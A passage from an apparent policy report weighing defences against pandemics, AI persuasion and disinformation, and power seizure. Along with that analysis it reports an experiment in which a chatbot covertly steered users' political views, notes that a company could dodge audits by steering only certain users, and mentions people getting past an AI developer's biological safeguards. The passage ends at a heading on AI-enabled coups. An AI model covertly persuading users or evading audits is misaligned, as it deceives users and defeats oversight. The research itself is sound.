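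Samples from sick people contain relatively high concentrations of whatever is making them ill. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Threat Net*, modelled a network of hospitals that would sequence samples from emergency patients and cover 30% of the American population. They estimated that it would cost $400–800 million a year and have a 95% chance of detecting a new Covid-like virus by the time ten patients had reached an emergency department and 79 people in the country had been infected. These results come from a simulation, but the laboratory step is realistic. Tan and colleagues (2024) validated an untargeted test for respiratory viruses that gives a result in 14 to 24 hours.

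Detecting an outbreak early is very valuable. If each case infects three others and a round of infection takes five days, an outbreak grows from 79 infections to 10,000 in about 22 days. But sewage is full of harmless viruses that no one has catalogued, and people would soon ignore a system that raised an alarm about each one. A funder should budget for a laboratory to investigate alarms and for an official who has agreed in advance what to do if one is real.

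### Respirators, filters and ultraviolet light

An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone half-mask with replaceable filters. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted one cuts the particles the wearer inhales by 90%. Disposable N95 respirators get the same rating, but hospitals ran out of them in 2020. At an illustrative $40 each, elastomeric respirators for 10 million nurses, grid operators and lorry drivers would cost $400 million, which is about the lower estimate for running the hospital network for one year. Workers could keep them for years.

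Trials have found much smaller benefits than the laboratory rating suggests. Loeb and colleagues (2022) assigned about 1,000 health workers in four countries to wear either N95s or ordinary medical masks around Covid patients. In the N95 group, 9.3% caught Covid, compared with 10.5% in the medical mask group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The workers took their respirators off to eat, travel and go home, and could catch Covid at any of those times. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in hundreds of Bangladeshi villages, in a trial of about 340,000 adults. Mask wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%.

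Solberg and colleagues (2024) asked about half of 4,600 Norwegian adults to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks. Of those, 8.9% reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others, a relative reduction of 27%. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced what they reported. But the trial measured only the benefit to the wearer, and masks also catch some of what infected people breathe out. If masks cut transmission by 27% in each direction, the combined cut when everyone wears one would be 1 − 0.73² = 47%. Nobody has shown that the two effects are equal, but trials of individuals probably understate how much masks would help if everyone wore them.

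Air cleaning requires less of people. In a room with well-mixed air, the concentration of germs is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clean air changes per hour. If ventilation provides three changes an hour and a purifier adds the equivalent of six more, the concentration falls to 3/9, or a third, of its level with ventilation alone. A purifier gives less protection to someone sitting face to face with an infected person, because they breathe in germs before the purifier can remove them.

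Far-UVC lamps can do much more on this measure. They emit ultraviolet light at about 222 nanometres, which damages germs but barely penetrates the dead outer layer of the skin or the eye's tear film. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Five lamps added the equivalent of 184 more air changes an hour, reducing the concentration of bacteria to 3/187, or 1.6%, of its original level.

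Evidence that air cleaning prevents illness is weaker, and not all of it concerns these lamps. In Philadelphia in 1941, Wells and colleagues found that 13% of susceptible pupils caught measles in classrooms with an older type of ultraviolet lamp, compared with 54% in classrooms without the lamps. A later study in rural New York, where children also mixed on school buses, found little benefit. Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found that Covid risk was at least 74% lower in those with mechanical ventilation, but the schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways.

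Randomised trials in Australian nursing homes have been less encouraging. In one, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, purifiers in 135 residents' rooms appeared to reduce the share who caught a respiratory infection from 45% to 35%, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put ultraviolet units, again of an older type, in shared areas. Infections fell by 9%, which could also have been due to chance.

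Long-term exposure is one of two safety questions about far-UVC. Welch and colleagues (2023) exposed hairless mice for 66 weeks and found no skin cancer, but studies of people have been short and small. Guidelines differ as a result. The international limit at 222 nanometres has been 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours. In 2022 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists raised its limits to about 160 for the eyes and 480 for the skin, which allow engineers to install much stronger systems.

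The lamps also produce a little ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with vapours from cleaning products to form fine particles. Good ventilation keeps the amounts low, but the lamps are most useful in rooms where ventilation is poor.

The physics behind the foundation's second proposal, to filter the air in schools and offices, is therefore sound, but the evidence from trials is rather weak. The foundation could fit filters in a randomly chosen half of the schools and track absences in all of them. It would then protect some children and also learn whether the rest of the programme was worth paying for. Respirators for essential workers need less proof before purchase, because they cost little and workers might otherwise have no protection in a severe outbreak.

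### How much protection is enough

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If each case infects three others, transmission must fall by more than two thirds for the outbreak to shrink.

No single measure in the trials came close to that, but the effects of combined measures multiply. One that cuts transmission by 45% reduces R from 3 to 3 × 0.55 = 1.65. A second with the same effect reduces it to 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.91. The table starts with 100 infected people and follows ten rounds of infection, or 50 days if each round takes five days.

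| Measures in place | R | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| One that cuts transmission by 45% | 1.65 | 15,000 |
| Two that each cut it by 45% | 0.91 | 38 |

A respirator that stops 90% of transmission cuts total transmission by 45% if people wear it for half of their risky contacts. Air cleaning does the same if it stops 90% of transmission in buildings that account for half the total. Their effects multiply only if people are just as likely to wear respirators in rooms with clean air as in rooms without. If people wear respirators only in offices that already have good filters, half of all transmission continues unchanged at home, and R falls only to about 1.5. R falls to 0.3 if they instead wear them exactly where the air is not cleaned. Where people use respirators can therefore determine whether the outbreak ends, which favours sending them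 to buses, crowded homes and clinics before well-ventilated offices.

Reducing the germs a person breathes in lowers their risk of infection by a smaller proportion when the initial dose is high. A standard model, the Wells–Riley equation, gives the chance of infection as 1 − e^(−d), where d is the dose. For a brief contact with d = 0.1, a tenfold reduction in dose lowers the chance from 9.5% to 1%. For someone who shares a bedroom with a patient and receives a dose of 5, the same reduction lowers it from 99% to 39%.

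A more contagious disease would be much harder to stop. Each measles case infects about 15 other people in a population without immunity, so transmission must fall by more than 93% for an outbreak to shrink. With four independent measures that each cut transmission by 45%, each case would still infect about 1.4 others. A fifth such measure would be needed to bring that number below 1.

Measures that don't bring R below 1 can still slow an outbreak. With R at 3, the outbreak in the table reaches a million new infections per round after about 42 days, but a single measure that cuts transmission by 45% delays this to about 92 days. The extra seven weeks are valuable if they are used to make a vaccine.

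### What slows vaccines down

Moderna's Covid vaccine shows where the time goes.

| Stage | Dates | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January 2020 | Knowledge from earlier work on related viruses |
| First clean batch and permission to test it | To 16 March | Manufacturing, quality checks and safety data |
| Early trials | 16 March to July | Two doses four weeks apart, then time for immunity to develop |
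| Large trial | 27 July to November | Waiting for enough volunteers to catch Covid |
| Review | 30 November to 18 December | Checking the data |

Design took two of the 342 days. An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened the process by less than 1%, though a better design might avoid a failed trial later.

Moderna's Covid vaccine trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and the researchers had to wait for infections because they could measure protection only by comparing how many people fell ill in each group. In the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had developed Covid, which gives an efficacy of about 94%. The better respirators and filters hold back a disease, the longer planners have to wait for the results of such a trial. Regulators could allow earlier use of a vaccine on the basis of immune responses if scientists already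 know which response protects against that family of viruses.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, has set a target of 100 days from identifying a new pathogen to having a vaccine ready for use. Before an outbreak, scientists develop and test a prototype vaccine for each important virus family, so that in an emergency they need only change the part that matches the new virus. Trial networks also sign contracts in advance, and factories stay in regular use by making other products. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that meeting the target for Covid would have prevented about 8 million deaths, and that better manufacturing and health systems would have raised the figure to about 11 million.

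Making a billion doses of a vaccine poses different problems from making the first. Factories need specialised ingredients, sterile vials and trained staff, and must test each batch. IFP notes that even in the fastest vaccine rollout in history, people in low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Advance purchase commitments can pay for spare capacity before anyone needs it.

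Even developing a vaccine in 100 days would be too slow on its own against the outbreak in the table. With R at 3, infections pass a million per round almost two months before the vaccine is ready. Existing antiviral drugs can help in the meantime if they happen to work. Researchers could start Covid trials of remdesivir in February 2020 because tests on people with Ebola had already provided safety data. American regulators authorised it that May based on the Covid trials, but its benefit was modest.

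### RAND, the Biodefense Commission and Harvard

In the summer of 2026, three American groups published strategies for countering AI-assisted biological threats. All three say that no single safeguard is enough and want tighter control over the step from a digital design to physical biological material. They disagree about which part of the attack path should get the most attention.

RAND's August report concentrates on preventing the release of a pathogen. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that the report covers only events about ten times as large as the Covid pandemic or worse. RAND sorts attackers into six types, from individuals with few resources to states whose science nearly matches America's. Its nine measures restrict information, restrict materials, look for signs of misuse and deter attackers. Cutting off materials may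 stop an individual but probably won't stop a state. States are easier to deter, however, because they have more to lose from retaliation. The hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be less effective if the United States acted alone.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) adds AI as the sixteenth priority in the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a 2021 technology plan. It calls for AI tools to spot outbreaks, design treatments and trace a pathogen's origin, and for secure facilities to test AI models before release. The original fifteen priorities already included better protective equipment and ways to stop transmission inside buildings.

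OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, in April 2026, and six weeks later presented Rosalind Biodefense as a way to strengthen society's resilience. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites both to support its view that specialised models can process surveillance data faster and more cheaply than earlier methods. Faster analysis would help only where hospitals or cities already collect samples.

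*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August report by a Harvard team led by Sherwood Randall, gives much more space to what happens after a release. It proposes a nationwide monitoring system with legal standards for how fast it must detect a threat, a trust fund to pay for that system, a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, and an authority to launch clinical trials quickly. The team hopes that attackers will give up if they expect to fail.

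| | RAND | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Sherwood Randall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Stopping a release | Using AI for defence and testing AI for danger | Every stage, from prevention to recovery |
| DNA synthesis | Restrict access to materials | Screening that adapts as threats change | Mandatory checks on orders, customers and benchtop machines |
| Biological data | Tiered access to the riskiest datasets | Curated datasets for defenders | A federal office, with tighter access to high-risk data |
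| After a release | Preparedness mainly as a deterrent | Faster diagnosis, treatment and tracing | Monitoring, emergency trials, reserve manufacturing and protective equipment |

The argument that resilience deters attacks is strongest for states. ScholarPeer reports that RAND considers ideologically driven groups hard to deter, and a laboratory accident cannot be deterred. Resilience is still worth paying for in those cases because it saves lives even if it deters no one. The Harvard team's principal recommendations include protective equipment, tests and prototype vaccines, but their main gap is air cleaning, since they omit the filters and lamps that would already be working when a new disease arrived.

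The sharpest trade-off concerns data, because information about how pathogens behave can help both vaccine designers and people who want to cause harm. Steph Guerra, lead author of the RAND report, told Axios that she worries more about open data from universities than about companies' data, because companies already keep theirs private. She favours producing more data for medicine while allowing only legitimate scientists to use the most dangerous datasets.

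This could work for new data, but nobody can withdraw a dataset that thousands of people have already downloaded. Applying for access also delays research, and a scientist at a small university in a poor country may struggle to prove that the work is legitimate. AI companies' restrictions already hinder research in similar ways. According to Axios, Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, but Anthropic does not make such abilities generally available in its most capable model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had got round its biological safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the company described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm. The safeguards had obstructed people who were probably doing ordinary research, and had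 not reliably kept them out.

The US government has so far placed its firmest limits on laboratory work. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts experiments that would create dangerous modified agents, even if the agents were designed on a computer. The Congressional Research Service says the policy does not restrict purely computational research unless a country or other entity of concern takes part. This protects most researchers' access to data and software, but it gives defenders no chance to intervene until someone is ready to make an agent. The November screening rules don't cover privately funded buyers, so the next check on them may depend on whether their DNA supplier has chosen to screen orders.

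## Defences against manipulation and disinformation

Respirators, vaccines and evacuation plans work only if people believe the officials who tell them what to do. An attacker can undermine that belief in four ways, and each requires different defences.

| Problem | What it might look like in an outbreak | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| False content | A post claims that the new vaccine causes infertility | Corrections attached to the post, and warnings beforehand |
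| Impersonation | A cloned voice of the health minister cancels the vaccination campaign | Signed media, and calling back on a known number |
| Coordinated fake accounts | Ten thousand invented parents announce that they will refuse the vaccine | Limits on how many accounts one person can run |
| Persuasive conversation | A chatbot talks a hesitant nurse out of the vaccine | Audits of chatbots, and chatbots that correct false beliefs |

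A defence against one form of manipulation or disinformation often does nothing about the others. A minister can lie in a properly signed video, and a real person with only one account can pass on a false story in good faith.

### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

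| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Debaters who came back after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters lost even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Their coaching had also let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

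The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. A platform could therefore weaken automated persuasion by capping the length and speed of replies from automated accounts, though a propagandist who ran a model on their own website could ignore the cap. Labelling messages as AI-written looks less promising. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an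 AI.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone by a follow-up about four and a half months later.

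Other experiments have also found AI highly persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Smithsonian Magazine reports that before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points. But these participants had agreed to the conversation, and people at home may never bring up politics with a chatbot.

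### One open conversation against eight weeks of hints

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test AI persuasion in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, then randomly split them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

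Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion was equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point (95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation to a shift of 21 points.

Part of the difference arose because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers chose the topic because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and after five weeks they added prompts to encourage such talk. The chatbot still raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Even among people the chatbot did argue with, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named the policy,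 compared with 212 in the open one.

The lasting difference is probably smaller than 21 to 1, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after ten months.

For a funder, the size of the audience matters as much as the size of the shift. If half of all voters used a chatbot that covertly favoured one side, and the 1-point estimate is right, the overall vote would move by half a point. A campaign that got 2% of voters to have an open conversation would move it by 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points, and those voters would know someone was trying to persuade them. The companies that run the most popular chatbots therefore deserve more attention than the many people who could build a persuasive bot but have no audience.

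A covert campaign leaves evidence in the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly put the same questions to each chatbot and look for new political slants. These audits are cheap, and a foundation could start them without the companies' permission. A company could evade a simple audit by steering only certain users, so auditors would need accounts with realistic histories. They should also repeat the work as the technology changes. The experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could also train a model to persuade.

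Users' reactions also provide some protection. Those in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. That would discourage a company that wants customers, but perhaps not a government that can require people to use its chatbot.

### How Community Notes works

Community Notes is the most widely studied defence against false content. The social network X started it in 2021, and Meta has adopted a version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It works in four steps:

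1. A contributor writes a short note on a misleading post and links to a source. Since September 2025, approved AI programs can write notes too.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. An algorithm estimates how helpful the note is once it has allowed for the raters' viewpoints.
4. If the estimate is at least 0.40 and the note passes some other checks, everyone sees it under the post. If the estimate is −0.08 or lower, the algorithm labels the note unhelpful. Anything in between waits for more ratings.

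Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, describe the model behind the third step. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is a constant for how generous raters are in general, i_u is how much more generous this rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n, each a position on a single line. The algorithm works out both positions from past ratings alone. When they are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, then compares only i_n with the 0.40 threshold.

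Suppose the constant is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, left-wing raters are at −1, and right-wing raters are at +1. Two notes each receive 90 ratings from the left and 10 from the right.

| | One-sided note | Broadly helpful note |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 80% |
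| Viewpoint of the note, f_n | −0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness of the note, i_n | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shown to everyone? | No | Yes |

For the one-sided note, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the right, which matches the ratings exactly. Another thousand helpful ratings from the left would not raise its score above 0.3, because the model already predicts helpful ratings from the left. A majority vote would have ranked this note above the other one.

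*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that the real algorithm is stricter. It pulls scores towards zero, as if every note began with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. The broadly helpful note would still score 0.55 with 100 ratings. With ten ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.32 and stay hidden, and it would need 18 to appear. This protects readers from notes that a few friends have pushed through, but it delays good notes.

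### Accurate, but often late

The Community Notes that appear on X are usually accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about Covid vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on the system at X, but outside medical researchers did the study. In a trial on the platform, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts those notes were attached to.

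Most proposed Community Notes are never published. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a study of X covering 2021 to January 2025 in which 8.3% of proposed notes were published, after an average delay of 26 hours.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, measured how much of a note's effect is lost to delay. They tracked 40,074 posts on X in 2023 and compared those that received a note with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but by only 11% over the whole life of the post, which implies that about three quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared. If a note had the same effect from the first minute, it would prevent about four times as many reposts.

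Crowd-sourced notes work worst in emergencies. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, sampled popular false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, which took 46 hours on average to appear. The British think tank Demos found that notes failed to mitigate the false information behind the riots in Britain that summer, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*. The Oversight Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or long-running conflict.

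AI has already removed one cause of delay, a shortage of people to write notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes published each day rose by 86% in about a year. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026. Independent evidence suggests AI notes can be good. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Centrist raters scored the AI's notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage shrank among raters with strong views, especially on the right.

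The bottleneck is now a shortage of ratings. Laprevotte found about 179,000 unpublished notes whose ratings were good enough but too few. He proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as for several notes X already published. When applied to past data, this rule added about 36,000 notes, which readers rated about as highly as the notes that only X's rule had published. However, it showed notes only about an hour earlier. A funder who cares about emergencies should therefore also look for ways to bring more raters to fast-spreading posts.

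Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, objects that automation has let a tiny group of people who run AI writers shape a system meant for ordinary users. Human raters still decide which notes appear, so they can reject a bad AI note, but they cannot approve one that nobody wrote. If half the notes come from one company's models, a blind spot in those models could leave a whole subject uncorrected.

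The algorithm has two further weaknesses. First, it places everyone on a single line, which suits a country with two political camps. In a country divided by language, religion and caste, the line may capture only one of those divisions, or something as trivial as support for a football star. Majority groups could then agree on a note that endangers a minority. Second, the algorithm assumes that raters act independently. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of its choice.

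### What a signature proves

The foundation's third proposal is tamper-evident labels for authentic photographs and video. These labels record where a file came from and how it has changed, which is known as content provenance. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

When a photographer takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It signs the hash with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate shows which manufacturer vouches for that key. Compatible editing software can add a signed entry for each change, such as a crop.

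A valid signature proves that the key holder signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It cannot prove that the scene was real, because a camera that signs its photos can photograph a fake image on a screen. It also cannot show that a caption is true. A genuine photograph of a crowded hospital in 2020 is misleading if someone presents it as today's news.

The proof also depends on the camera. In September 2025, a photographer found that a Nikon model's multiple-exposure mode let users sign a picture the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates.

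Labels often disappear before anyone sees them. The signed record is usually stored with the picture as extra information called metadata. Many platforms strip metadata when they compress an upload, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI-generated video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. An invisible watermark can help a platform find the lost record, but a determined forger may be able to remove the watermark.

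A missing label therefore proves nothing, and viewers may not realise that. Feng and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people social media posts with and without provenance information. The information helped people doubt deceptive media, but when it was incomplete or invalid, it sometimes led them to disbelieve honest media. If the public comes to expect a signature, people could disbelieve a witness who films police violence on a phone too old to add one. Even a witness whose phone can add a signature might not want one if it helps the police identify them.

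The proposal is more promising for a small number of official sources than for every camera. A health ministry, an election commission and the main news agencies could sign everything they publish, and the foundation could pay platforms' engineers to preserve the signatures and display them clearly. Viewers would then know to check any emergency order that lacks the ministry's mark. This would deal with impersonation of the people whose words matter most in a crisis, and let a government show that footage is real when opponents dismiss it as AI.

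Private impersonation needs a simpler defence. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Requiring staff to confirm large payments by calling a known number costs almost nothing and would probably have stopped the fraud.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Fake accounts are cheap because platforms mostly check for a phone number. Researchers at the University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that passing this check cost an average of about 10 cents in Britain, 26 cents in the United States and almost $5 in Japan. At the British price, verifying accounts for the ten thousand invented parents would cost about $1,000.

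Proof of personhood makes fake accounts harder to create in bulk by showing that each account belongs to a real person who has not already opened one. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues describe how this could work without revealing who the person is. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each applicant once and gives them one digital credential. When the person joins a website, their phone produces a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential, without disclosing which one. It also produces a code that stays the same each time that person uses that website but differs on every other website, so a website can detect a second account and websites cannot track someone by comparing codes.

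The issuer's check is harder to make private. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to stop anyone registering twice. Spain and Portugal ordered it to stop collecting the data in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' data in 2025. World says that it deletes the images and keeps only encrypted codes. If iris data leaks, people can't change their eyes as they would a password. Checking government documents instead avoids the scan, but it excludes people without papers and lets an oppressive state decide who may speak.

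People can also rent out their credentials. If poor people would do so for $20 each, ten thousand accounts would cost $200,000, which would deter a prankster but not a large state. Buterin has argued that several kinds of issuer should coexist so that none controls who counts as a person. Someone could then get a credential from each of five issuers and run five accounts, but that is a minor drawback compared with having a central gatekeeper.

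Requiring such proof for every post would end much of the anonymity that dissidents and abuse victims rely on. It makes more sense where the number of participants affects the result, as in petitions, public consultations and Community Notes ratings. Elsewhere, platforms can look for signs of coordination, such as hundreds of accounts posting the same links within seconds of each other, although AI makes it easier to vary the wording and timing.

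### Changing minds back

The qualities that make AI good at misleading people also make it good at correcting them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Each person then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and judged 99% of them true. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials of such dialogues, in which the average reduction was 0.45 standard deviations, slightly more than in their own open conversation.

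Getting people to take part in these dialogues is a problem, as it is with hostile ones, because someone who believes the health ministry is lying has little reason to talk to its chatbot. The dialogues are more likely to work where people already ask questions. Many users of X tag its chatbot, Grok, under a post to ask whether the post is true, and a well-sourced answer there reaches someone who wants one. Funders could pay to test and improve those answers rather than build a new service.

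An AI's answers have to be right, since people tend to follow wrong ones too. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people headlines with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it was unsure about a false headline, people believed the headline more. Overall, the fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result is a reason to measure the effect on readers as well as the model's accuracy. Community Notes has the advantage that human raters see an AI's mistakes before the public does.

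Prebunking warns people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short YouTube video advertisements about two techniques, emotionally manipulative language and false choices. When tested within a day, viewers were about five percentage points more likely to identify the technique. The gain is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people who would never start a conversation about disinformation.

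The effect of prebunking may not last without reminders. Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the benefit of a prebunking game lasted for three months when they tested players regularly, but faded within about two months when they didn't. Critics also doubt that the games teach people to tell true news from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that players mostly became more suspicious of all news, including true news, which could do harm in an outbreak. A safer use of prebunking is to warn people about a specific rumour that officials expect, such as the claim that a vaccine causes infertility, and explain what the evidence shows, shortly before the vaccine arrives.

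### Is disinformation a catastrophe in itself?

About half of the national security practitioners in the 2026 survey put automated disinformation among their top three AI threats. Researchers disagree about whether it belongs there.

Those who see a direct threat argue that a society can lose the ability to agree on facts and therefore to govern itself. Seger and colleagues (2020), in a report for the Alan Turing Institute, call this a problem of "epistemic security". Propaganda has also contributed directly to mass killing. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared Rwandan villages with good and bad reception of a radio station that urged people to murder Tutsis, and estimated that its broadcasts caused about 10% of the participation in the 1994 genocide.

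Sceptics reply that most people see little false content and that those who see a lot already agree with it. Budak and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research and found that exposure is concentrated among a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek out such content. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) add that AI mainly increases the supply of falsehoods, but demand and attention limit their influence. The Rwandan broadcasts fit this view in one respect, since the killing also required militias and a government that wanted it.

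On this account, disinformation does damage mostly by weakening the response to other threats. The evidence here is stronger, but it does not support the usual tools. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how links on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to take a Covid vaccine in early 2021. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered it by about 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged posts that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by about 2.3 points, because far more people saw them. One of the most viewed was an accurate newspaper story about a doctor who died two weeks after his injection. Neither a fact-check nor a signature would have caught it, although a note explaining how rarely such deaths occur might have helped.

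The main uncertainty is whether scarce attention will keep limiting persuasion. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. If people come to rely on one AI adviser for news, health and money, its owner will have many more opportunities to persuade them than the experiment's chatbot had, and past studies of social media will be a poor guide.

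A funder who thinks the direct threat is real has reason to fund protections for the whole information system, such as personhood credentials, provenance on ordinary phones and permanent audits of chatbots. One who agrees with the sceptics should fund information projects for particular emergencies. For an outbreak, that means signed announcements, tested answers to the most likely rumours and local doctors ready to give them. The funder would then measure success by how many people take the vaccine rather than how many false posts are removed.

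Chatbot audits and signed emergency messages are worth funding on either view, because they are cheap and could be working before the next crisis. Universal credentials are much harder to justify unless the direct threat is real, since everyone would lose some privacy from the first day. For the foundation, the best version of the third proposal is narrow. It starts with the ministries and news agencies people would turn to in an emergency, and makes sure the label is still intact when it reaches people's phones.

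## Defences against the seizure of political power

Most defences against hackers, pathogens and rumours depend on the people in charge wanting them to work, but a president, a general or the head of an AI company who is trying to take power wants them to fail. For example, a digital signature can prove that an emergency order came from the government, but that doesn't help when the government is the attacker.

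### Why seizing power takes so many people

Coup leaders need other people to arrest members of parliament, guard the prisoners, announce the takeover on television and keep paying the police. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination game. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win, and plotters try to look as if they have already won. Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed.

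A few refusals to follow orders can be enough to stop a coup. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day.

Rulers also need many people to stay in power. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Any of them could leak a file or warn a friend. AI systems that listen to calls and read letters could do much of this work with a small fraction of the staff, and a ruler could choose those few for their loyalty.

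### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

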